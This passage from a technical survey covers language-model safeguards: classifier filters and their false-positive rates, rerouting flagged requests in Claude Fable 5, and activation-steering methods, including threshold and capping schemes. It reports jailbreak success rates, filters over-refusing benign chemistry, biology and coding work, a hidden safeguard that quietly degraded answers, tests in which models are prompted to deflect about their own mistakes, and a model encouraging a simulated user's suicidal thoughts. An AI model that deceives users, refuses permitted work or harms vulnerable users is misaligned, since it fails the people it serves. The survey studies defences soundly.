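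where $\bar z_t$ is the classifier's score for harm, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. A low score on a harmless opening gets little weight, even if the conversation later turns harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a lot. The averaging keeps one odd token from stopping a reply. With refusals on a public set of chats held at 0.1%, each of the two changes reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the combination reduced it most.

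The rest of the software has to act promptly when the classifier flags a reply. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

### Constitutional classifiers on real traffic

The "constitution" in these systems is a list of rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. For chemical weapons, the rules restrict content such as how to purify restricted chemicals and allow content such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model writes example prompts and replies of both kinds, and the developers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply.

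Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype filter tuned for resistance to attack, which refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then expanded the list of harmless categories, recalibrated the thresholds and narrowed the restricted subject to chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the new filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over the model alone. That is about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. The increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filter blocked 95% of a set of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear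 weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

The 2026 system uses two stages. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations, screens every exchange with almost no extra computation. If its score is high, a larger classifier scores the prompt and reply together, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it act on the traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. A false alarm from the probe usually adds some computation but doesn't block the reply.

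They also compared four designs:

| Design | Refusals per million production requests | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and reply classifiers | 730 | 100 | 19 |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 380 | 150 | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 360 | 28 | 9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 500 | 3.5 | 5 |

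The jailbreak rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the ranking of the three newer designs is uncertain. The final design needed much less computing, but it refused more requests than the two before it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this design uses about 1% of the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0.

The same summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. The paper's figure counts every flagged query, including any that were harmful, so the share of traffic blocked by mistake could be lower. The 87% drop is measured from the earlier 0.38%, which came from different traffic and different rules. The drop is about a third when measured from the older design in the table.

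### Sending flagged requests to another model

A filter's mistakes can matter less to users if a weaker model answers the flagged requests instead of the system refusing them. Anthropic took this approach when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with the same underlying model and stricter safeguards. When classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the others, according to the company, Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5, as expected with a filter that passes text unchanged.

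The losses were concentrated in a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when they counted as failures. Rerouting therefore scored almost 38 points higher than blocking would have.

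A later release allows a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Apart from variation between runs, the stricter safeguards lowered the score on that test by about five points, even with other models taking over the flagged tasks.

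Many of Fable 5's false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block anyway, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June it added a classifier that blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often, even though Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses that the cyber classifiers are not meant to block.

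Later updates reduced the number of flags. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut the rerouting of biology queries to another model by about 85% in testing. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design was still rerouted. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session, partly because it now allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities. That part of the expected drop came from a rule change, so it doesn't show that the classifier had become more accurate.

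When rerouting comes with a notice, users at least know that something has changed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard, invisible to users, on requests about developing frontier language models. The original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists changed prompts, steering vectors and light retraining among the safeguard's methods for limiting the model's effectiveness. A user whose harmless request triggered it could receive a worse answer with no sign that a safeguard was responsible. Software developer Simon Willison reported that the company apologised after an outcry and switched to visible rerouting.

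### Where blocking falls short

Blocking a bad answer doesn't supply a good one. If one sentence in a mostly useful reply is unacceptable, the user loses the whole reply unless the system can repair or resample it. Rerouting the request to a second model may not help, since that model has its own safeguards. If it also blocks the request, Anthropic advises users to edit the message and try again.

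Delays like this matter most in urgent work. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), writing for the security company Cisco Talos, says that restrictive models hamper teams responding to cyberattacks in real time. This is a vendor's view, but incident response is also a benign use that Anthropic's classifiers are not meant to block.

Filters that read only the prompt are even less precise. If a model would answer a borderline question acceptably nine times in ten, an output filter can pass those nine replies, while a prompt filter has to accept or reject all ten. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Fable 5's classifiers as screening prompts before the model could reply.

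Checking a conversation after the user has the reply means that benign users never lose an answer, but harmful users also get theirs. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A blocking filter with the same false-positive rate would refuse 10,000 of every million benign requests.

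That delay is a bigger problem with agents, which act as well as write. Once an agent has sent an email or deleted a database, flagging the transcript doesn't undo it, so the filter has to check each command before the software carries it out. Stopping is usually harmless in a chat, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records can leave them split between two systems. Safety filters for drones and robots have a fallback policy for this reason, and a filter for agents needs one too, such as restoring the old records before stopping the agent.

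## Steering every token, and making the edit smaller

Activation steering changes a model's internal computation while it writes, so it can turn what would have been a bad reply into a good one. An output filter can act only after the model has written something. In its simplest form, however, steering makes the same change at every token of every reply, including replies that would have been acceptable without it.

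### Building a steering vector

A developer starts with two sets of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as polite and rude replies. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average of one set from the average of the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^{-}$$

*Selective Steering* (2026) describes this difference of means as the most established way to construct a steering vector. An early method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts; Ostermann and colleagues give the example of "Love" and "Hate". Two prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the intended contrast, such as spelling, and those differences end up in the vector. Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs, so differences that don't recur mostly cancel. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation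 Spaces* (2026) points out that when the pairs are matched and equally weighted, the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the means.

Averaging doesn't remove an accidental difference that recurs across the examples. If the polite examples are also longer, the vector points partly towards length. The vector also depends on the comparison set, since subtracting rude replies gives a different direction from subtracting neutral ones.

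To steer the model, the developer picks a strength $\alpha$ and adds the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Activation Addition does this at one token position, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Many later methods do it at every token of the reply with the same $\alpha$. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also steers every token, but makes the strength proportional to the length of each token's activation.

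### What the shift does to a good output

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the projection, an activation's component along $v$, averages −1 in rude replies and 3 in polite ones. Steering with a strength of 4 raises the rude average to 3, the original polite average. It also raises the polite average from 3 to 7, which may be higher than any projection the model produces without steering.

The effect on the output is easiest to calculate if the developer steers after the last layer and we ignore normalisation. The score of a token $a$ is then $w_a \cdot h$, where $w_a$ is that token's row of the matrix $W_U$. Adding $\alpha v$ raises the score by $\alpha\, w_a \cdot v$, so the odds between two tokens become

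$$\frac{p'(a)}{p'(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\; e^{\alpha (w_a - w_b)\cdot v}$$

This is the exponential-tilting formula from reinforcement learning, applied to one token at a time, with $w_a \cdot v$ as the reward and $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$. The reward is graded, so steering also shifts probability among tokens that were all acceptable. If two acceptable opening tokens are equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, setting $\alpha = 4$ makes the split 60 to 40.

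The effect of steering at an earlier layer has no such simple formula, because the layers above process the shifted activation non-linearly and attention carries the shift to later tokens. The total effect can be large. For example, Sheng and colleagues' refusal direction made the model refuse nearly all the safe XSTest questions.

### Removing or rotating instead of adding

Directional ablation subtracts whatever component an activation has along the steering vector. With $d$ for the vector scaled to length 1,

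$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\, d$$

Ablation sets the projection onto $d$ to zero at every token. It doesn't change an activation that had no component along $d$, which makes it more selective than addition. But ordinary activations may not have a projection of zero. If their projection averages −1, ablation shifts them by 1 on average. Ablation also has no strength setting. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can only erase a direction, not amplify or weaken it.

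Other methods rotate the activation and keep its length, because a change in length can itself disturb the model. Spherical interpolation, or Slerp, rotates the activation in the plane containing it and $d$ until the cosine of the angle between them reaches a chosen value. Angular Steering rotates only the part of the activation that lies in one fixed plane, so it can't always reach the chosen cosine.

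Rotating to a fixed cosine can also move an activation in the wrong direction. If the target is 0.6 and the activation's cosine is already 0.7, the rotation lowers it to 0.6. Similarly, a target of exactly 99% acceptable outputs would mean making a model worse if it already exceeded 99%.

### Why equal steps can have unequal costs

Spherical interpolation takes the shortest route to the chosen cosine. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the shortest edit isn't always the least disruptive, because models use some directions in activation space much more than others.

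Let $h$ be the original activation and $x$ the steered one, both scaled to length 1. Take some feature other than the target, such as the language of the text, and let $f$ be its direction. The edit changes the component along $f$ by $f \cdot (x-h)$. Squaring this change and averaging over the non-target features gives the collateral cost:

$$J(x) = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\, (x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top]$$

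Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the researchers replace $f$ with the model's activations on 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. An activation is roughly a weighted sum of features, so this gives more weight to features that are common, strong or often active together. They then measure how much an edit disturbs the inside of the model by averaging its squared overlap (dot product) with these activations. This measure doesn't account for whether the output was acceptable.

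Suppose that, in two dimensions, ordinary activations are typically five times as large along the first axis as along the second, with no correlation between them. After rescaling, $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.04. The penalty for a step of length 0.5 is 0.25 along the first axis, 0.01 along the second and 0.13 in the direction halfway between them.

### Searching for the cheapest edit

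Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, fixes an alignment budget $c$, which is the cosine that the steered activation must have with $d$. Among the vectors that meet it, COAST looks for the cheapest:

$$\min_x\; (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x\| = 1,\;\; d \cdot x = c$$

In three dimensions, the vectors that meet both conditions form a circle on the unit sphere, like a line of latitude with $d$ as the pole. In a real model with thousands of dimensions they form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. COAST starts at the point that spherical interpolation would choose:

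$$x_0 = c\,d + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\frac{h - (d\cdot h)\,d}{\|h - (d\cdot h)\,d\|}$$

It then computes the gradient of the objective, $2\Sigma(x-h)$, removes the component that would change the length or the cosine, and moves downhill along the smaller sphere, so every point along the way meets the budget exactly. The researchers prove that a continuous version of this search, from this starting point, converges to the global minimum.

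Adding a third axis to the example, with a weight of 0.04 and $d$ pointing along it, shows how the search works. With $h = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $c = 0.6$, spherical interpolation gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), a weighted change of 0.030. The point with the smallest weighted change, 0.017, is about (0.59, 0.54, 0.6). That edit is slightly longer, 0.65 against 0.63, but it hardly changes the heavily weighted first component. Movement along $d$ contributes 0.014 to both totals, which is unavoidable because the edit must reach $c$ along $d$.

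For speed, the researchers took only one step of size 0.3 in their experiments. In this example, one such step lowers the cost to 0.022, which is about 60% of the way to the lowest possible cost.

COAST reduces to spherical interpolation when it penalises movement equally in every direction. The budget fixes the movement along $d$, so only the sideways movement can shrink, and spherical interpolation already minimises that. Minimising the worst case over all features at or near right angles to $d$ also gives spherical interpolation.

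### How much COAST gains

On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation below −0.9 between collateral cost and accuracy on each of six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The data points came from vector addition and COAST at different strengths, and stronger steering tends to both raise the collateral cost and lower accuracy. The correlation therefore supports using the collateral cost as a warning sign, but doesn't show that it predicts damage better than the length of the edit would.

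In the experiments, the researchers multiplied $c$ by the absolute value of each activation's existing cosine with $d$, so an activation at right angles to $d$ stays where it is. They used this rule for spherical interpolation as well. Holding every token to the same cosine would have forced large rotations on tokens unrelated to the target.

COAST did much better than two older methods. On Gemma-2-9B, vector addition reached 30–40% steering success only with a 10–20% drop in benchmark performance, while Angular Steering preserved benchmark performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Across four models, COAST improved steering success by up to 30% over Angular Steering, and accuracy by up to 20% over vector addition at the same success rate.

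Its gain over spherical interpolation is very small. These averages cover the whole range of steering strengths:

| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |

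On Gemma-2-9B the accuracy gain is 0.29 points, and all of it comes from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where the score rose from 83.39% to 85.21%. The other five benchmarks barely changed. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so a gain this size could be noise, but COAST also scored higher on GSM8K with the other three models. GSM8K requires worked solutions, and small changes at each token may add up more there than in multiple-choice answers.

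Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST falls behind in some cases because its step is too large. Spherical interpolation shares COAST's rotation and token-by-token budget and does almost as well, so most of COAST's advantage over vector addition probably comes from those two features, and little from the weighting by $\Sigma$. The weighting adds little time, though, since COAST generated text only 0.9–4.0% more slowly than the unsteered model.

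### Steering fewer dimensions

Another way to shrink the edit is to change fewer of the numbers in an activation. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, start from the fact that multiplying an activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ gives a sum over its dimensions:

$$Wx = \sum_i x_i W_{:,i}$$

Each number $x_i$ controls how much column $i$ contributes to the result. Different columns favour different output tokens, so a vector that shifts all the dimensions together makes harmful changes along with useful ones.

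The researchers tested this on a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The unsteered model scored 70.52% on yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Steering all 128 of the head's dimensions raised the score to 73.70% with the better of two methods. Steering dimension 84 alone raised it to 74.53%, while steering some other dimensions lowered the score.

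Their method, AUSteer, ranks dimensions using contrasting pairs of correct and incorrect answers. For each dimension, it counts how often the value is higher in the correct answer than in the incorrect one. A dimension that is nearly always higher, or nearly always lower, ranks high. AUSteer then multiplies the top-ranked dimensions by a factor that depends on this consistency. With a strength of 0.5, a dimension that is higher in 90% of pairs grows by 45%, and one that is lower in 90% of pairs shrinks by 45%.

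AUSteer changed at most 100 dimensions, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) changed 3,584 or 4,096. These are average accuracies on five reasoning and mathematics tasks, with AUSteer applied to the feed-forward networks:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | AUSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.01% | 58.47% | 61.34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.21% | 81.11% | 83.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.64% | 80.63% | 81.50% |

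On Gemma-2-9B, choosing the dimensions at random gave only 79.08%, so the ranking accounts for most of the gain. Adding a fixed vector to the chosen dimensions instead of scaling them gave 82.05%.

These scores measure success at the tasks the steering was meant to improve, not how many correct answers became wrong or what happened to unrelated behaviour. The number of edited dimensions also doesn't reliably predict how much the output changes. When Feng and colleagues scaled up one dimension far enough, the model's next-token distribution converged to the one that dimension favours, whatever the model would otherwise have written.

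### Steering compared with prompting

Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model can work better than steering its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could get two Gemma-2 models to include each of 500 concepts in replies to ordinary instructions. An automatic judge gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

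| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns edits to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder (a dictionary of features learned without labels) | 0.165 |

In AxBench, difference-of-means vectors were among the best at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a vector can be good at recognising a behaviour and poor at producing it. Raising the strength lowered the relevance score for every steering method. Steering in AxBench is meant to change every reply rather than correct a few bad ones, but this loss of relevance would also affect benign inputs.

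In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting by training steering on preferences between replies. When used to suppress a concept, their method also withstood attacks that defeated prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. With features chosen and labelled using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call such steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production.

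*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) examines why prompting works better than activation steering. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same replies through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering shifts them all equally. They therefore trained a small function to set the steering strength at each token from its activation. The function can return zero, and the method then adds nothing to that token at that layer. The method outperformed earlier activation steering and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

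A broader comparison is less favourable to steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, including AUSteer, a form of spherical steering and Heyman and Vandeputte's method. They also measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the expression of the concept and the side effects. Steering often still worked on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, but the side effects tended to get worse.

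### The limit of smaller edits

For weak steering after the last layer, the KL divergence per token is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot v)$$

where the variance is over the base model's next-token distribution. If $w \cdot v$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, a strength of 1 costs about 0.005 nats per token, or 2.5 nats over a reply of 500 tokens. Halving the strength cuts that to about 0.6 nats, and a tenth of the strength costs 0.025.

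A smaller edit can therefore greatly reduce unintended changes, but a method that applies it at every token still edits acceptable outputs. Keeping those outputs exactly as they were requires a rule for when not to steer, such as a threshold on the projection or a gate on the input.

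## Steering only activations that fall below a threshold

A threshold rule decides token by token whether to steer. It computes the token's projection on the steering vector and compares it with a fixed threshold. If the projection is too low, the rule raises it. Otherwise the activation passes to the next layer unchanged. With $d$ for the steering vector scaled to length 1, $\rho = d \cdot h$ for the projection and $m$ for the threshold,

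$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \delta(\rho)\, d & \text{if } \rho < m \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Methods of this kind differ in the size of the shift, $\delta$. They resemble a robot's safety filter, but they test a number inside the model rather than its output. Some tokens in a good answer can therefore fail the test, and a bad answer may pass it at every token.

### The shortest edit that passes the test

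An early version borrowed its mathematics from control engineering. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, trained a linear classifier at each layer to estimate how likely the text was to be toxic. The estimate is $\sigma(w \cdot h)$, where $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $\sigma$ converts any score into a probability. The developer chooses the highest probability to allow, $p$, and the method adds

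$$\theta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w \quad \text{if } \sigma(w \cdot h) > p, \qquad \theta = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The numerator is the gap between the highest allowed score and the activation's score. Moving the activation at right angles to $w$ doesn't change its score, so the shortest edit that closes the gap is parallel to $w$.

In most of their experiments, Cheng and Amo Alonso applied this rule at every layer from about the eighth upwards. An edit at one layer changes the activations in all the layers above it, so finding the smallest total edit would require optimising all the layers together, which is too slow during generation. They instead minimise each layer's edit separately, so the total can be larger than necessary.

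The base model's continuations were already acceptable for half of the toxicity and negative-sentiment test prompts. On these prompts, LiSeCo kept toxicity, sentiment and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under another model) close to the base model's scores. Activation Addition made the continuations less natural, and so did prompting an instruction-trained version of the model to avoid negative content. These scores don't measure how many continuations stayed the same word for word.

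The method guarantees that edited activations meet the limit, but not that the generated text does. That would require the classifier to predict the finished text's score exactly from any possible activation. In practice, the classifier was about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment, and some continuations were still toxic or negative even under the strictest limits.

Another problem is that LiSeCo can be less effective on unfamiliar text. Cheng and Amo Alonso also used it to make models continue English text in Spanish. With Gemma-2-2B, the average probability that the output was Spanish was 0.91 on text like the training data, 0.61 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 on computer code. With Llama-3-8B, it was still 0.89 on code.

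### Target, mirror and cap

Reaching the threshold may not be enough to change what the model writes, so some methods push the projection further. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had a model respond to 50 scenarios under an honest and a dishonest system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model), then trained a classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier supplies the direction $d$, and the threshold $m$ is the projection at which it rates honesty and dishonesty equally likely.

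Their first method, steer-to-target, moves every token below the threshold to one fixed projection:

$$\delta = s - \rho, \qquad s = \mu_+ + \alpha\sigma_+$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of honest responses, and $\alpha$ sets how far into the honest range the target lies. Their second method, steer-to-mirror, reflects the token across the threshold:

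$$\delta = 2\alpha(m - \rho)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token ends up as far above the threshold as it started below it.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses activation capping, which, despite its name, sets a floor. If an activation's projection $\rho$ is below the threshold $m$, the method raises it to $m$; otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. The shift, $\delta = m - \rho$, is the shortest edit that reaches the threshold, as in LiSeCo.

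Suppose the threshold is 2, the target is 5, and four tokens have projections of 6, 2.1, 1.9 and −1. With $\alpha = 1$ for mirroring, the methods produce these projections:

| Before | Steer-to-target | Steer-to-mirror | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.9 | 5 | 2.1 | 2 |
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Steer-to-target leaves the token at 2.1 alone but moves the token at 1.9 by 3.1, even though the two were almost identical before steering. A difference as small as a rounding error can therefore determine whether a token near the threshold gets a large edit or none. Mirroring and capping have no such jump, because their edits shrink to zero as the projection approaches the threshold. However, mirroring reverses the order of the tokens below the threshold, so the token that started at −1 ends up well above the one that started at 1.9.

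In their honesty experiments, Herbster and colleagues used much stronger settings than these. Their mirroring strength of 4 makes the shift eight times the shortfall, which in the example would move 1.9 to 2.7 and −1 to 23. For steer-to-target they used $\alpha = 36$, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the honest mean. This is less extreme than it sounds because $\sigma_+$ is calculated from averages over whole responses, which vary less than values for single tokens.

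### How one edit spreads

If no token's activation falls below the threshold in the prompt or the reply, the method changes nothing. With any given seed, the output is therefore the same as the base model's, apart from the usual noise between runs.

A single edit can break this guarantee for the rest of the reply. It may change which token the model outputs. If it doesn't, it still affects how the model processes later tokens, as *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes, so a later token can change even when its own projection is well above the threshold.

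*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces this route for a refusal vector. Attention uses weights, which set how much each token reads from each earlier one, and value vectors, which hold what it reads. Freezing the weights at their unsteered levels barely affected the steering. Removing the refusal vector's effect on the value vectors changed the average success rate of attacks by at least 45%. So the steering worked mainly by changing the information tokens pass on, and hardly at all by redirecting attention.

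In Herbster and colleagues' results, most of the improvement came from also steering the prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B under a dishonest system prompt, steer-to-target raised an honesty score from 24 to 42 out of 100 when it acted only on the reply's tokens, and to 77 when it acted on the prompt as well. Steering the prompt could also affect benign inputs. If the activation at one word in a harmless question fell below the threshold, steering it could change the whole answer.

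To leave whole replies unchanged, the threshold must trigger edits on very few benign tokens. If each token in a benign reply had an independent 1% chance of being edited, only 0.7% of 500-token replies would remain unedited, compared with 95% if the chance were 0.01%. In practice, projections on neighbouring tokens are correlated, which probably concentrates the edits in fewer replies.

### Capability and repetition

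Herbster and colleagues tested their methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the honesty test, the system prompt describes a mistake the model has made, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and tells it to deflect when the affected user asks about it. In the compassion test, the system prompt makes the model dismissive towards people in distress. An automatic judge scored the replies from 0 to 100. The researchers then ran the steered models on ordinary benchmarks, where there was nothing to correct.

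These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with the strength chosen separately for each method:

| | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform steering | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Steer-to-target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Steer-to-mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

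With well-intentioned system prompts and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion. Mirroring lowered MMLU scores the least but also corrected the least, so some of its advantage may come from weaker steering. Steer-to-target worked well for compassion but badly for honesty, where it lowered MMLU scores more than uniform steering did.

On Qwen3.6-27B, both threshold methods, steer-to-target and mirroring, stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered MMLU score. Uniform steering again corrected honesty more, reaching 80, compared with 66 for steer-to-target and 54 for mirroring. For compassion, however, uniform steering reached 71, compared with 77 for steer-to-target and 78 for mirroring, so a threshold doesn't always weaken the correction.

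A third test, on abusive language, is more informative because the researchers had not used it to develop the methods. All three methods removed most of the abuse from Llama-3.3-70B's replies. On AlpacaEval, where the unsteered model scores 50%, steer-to-target stayed between 44% and 51% at every strength and mirroring between 49% and 53%. Uniform steering fell to 6% at the strength that best suppressed abuse. The researchers measured abuse and AlpacaEval at slightly different layers, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

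Steering every token also made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. The researchers ran 20 five-turn conversations for honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations for compassion, and counted how often the model reused sentences and four-word sequences. Some repetition is normal as a conversation grows. On Llama-3.3-70B, uniform steering added the most, steer-to-target added less, and mirroring added the least. With uniform compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while with mirroring it stayed stable. All of these conversations had malicious system prompts, so they show side effects on replies that needed correcting. The benchmarks are better evidence about benign inputs.

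Checking the threshold costs almost nothing. Generation on Llama-3.3-70B took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues use capping to keep a model in its assistant character, a broader target than honesty. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but the models can drift into other characters. To find the direction that separates the assistant from the others, the researchers prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the activations. They call this direction the Assistant Axis and compute it as the average activation in the default character minus the average across the roles.

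In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the projection on this axis stayed within the Assistant's normal range. It fell in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the model's own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the model responded to the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

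A larger test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to take on a harmful character. Without steering, these succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping was useful only when applied to several neighbouring layers. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. A rate of 80%, for example, would fall to about 32%.

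Lu and colleagues found no loss of capability on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. However, the researchers used these same benchmarks to choose the layers and the threshold, comparing settings by the sum of the four changes in score. The chosen setting is therefore likely to score a little better on these benchmarks than on new ones.

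### Ordinary tokens below the threshold

Steering for honesty with steer-to-target lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues had trained their classifier to separate honest from dishonest accounts of a mistake, using data that contained no neutral text. On this model, tokens from ordinary benchmark questions had projections near or below the honesty threshold, so steer-to-target treated many of them as dishonest and moved them all the way to the target.

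Mirroring used the same threshold and lost only about 3 points, because it makes only small edits to tokens just below the threshold. Mirroring therefore makes a badly placed threshold less harmful, but it still edits just as many kinds of ordinary token. On Qwen3.6-27B, honesty steering with steer-to-target lost at most 0.6 points, so the problem depends on where a model's neutral text lies relative to the threshold.

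A developer could check this before deployment by measuring projections on benign text and lowering the threshold until few tokens fall below it. This works well if benign and dishonest projections are far apart, but if they overlap, a lower threshold also misses more dishonest tokens. Projections for honest and dishonest responses partly overlapped on Llama-3.3-70B, so there may be no honesty threshold that steers every dishonest token and nothing else.

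With capping, ordinary tokens fall below the threshold by design. Lu and colleagues tried four thresholds and got the best trade-off with the 25th percentile of the projections in their sample, which is roughly the average projection of the Assistant's own responses. If the Assistant's token projections followed a bell curve centred on this threshold, capping would edit half of them, by an average of 0.8 standard deviations. The benchmark scores suggest that these edits do little harm, but a model capped this way rarely produces exactly the same text as the base model.

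Some departures from the Assistant are also harmless. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" roles lie at similar distances from it, although the demon role led to more harmful answers, so a threshold on this one axis can't separate the two. Requests for a particular voice in creative writing also lowered the projection, so capping may weaken a voice that a user legitimately asked for. None of the four benchmarks focuses on fiction or role-play.

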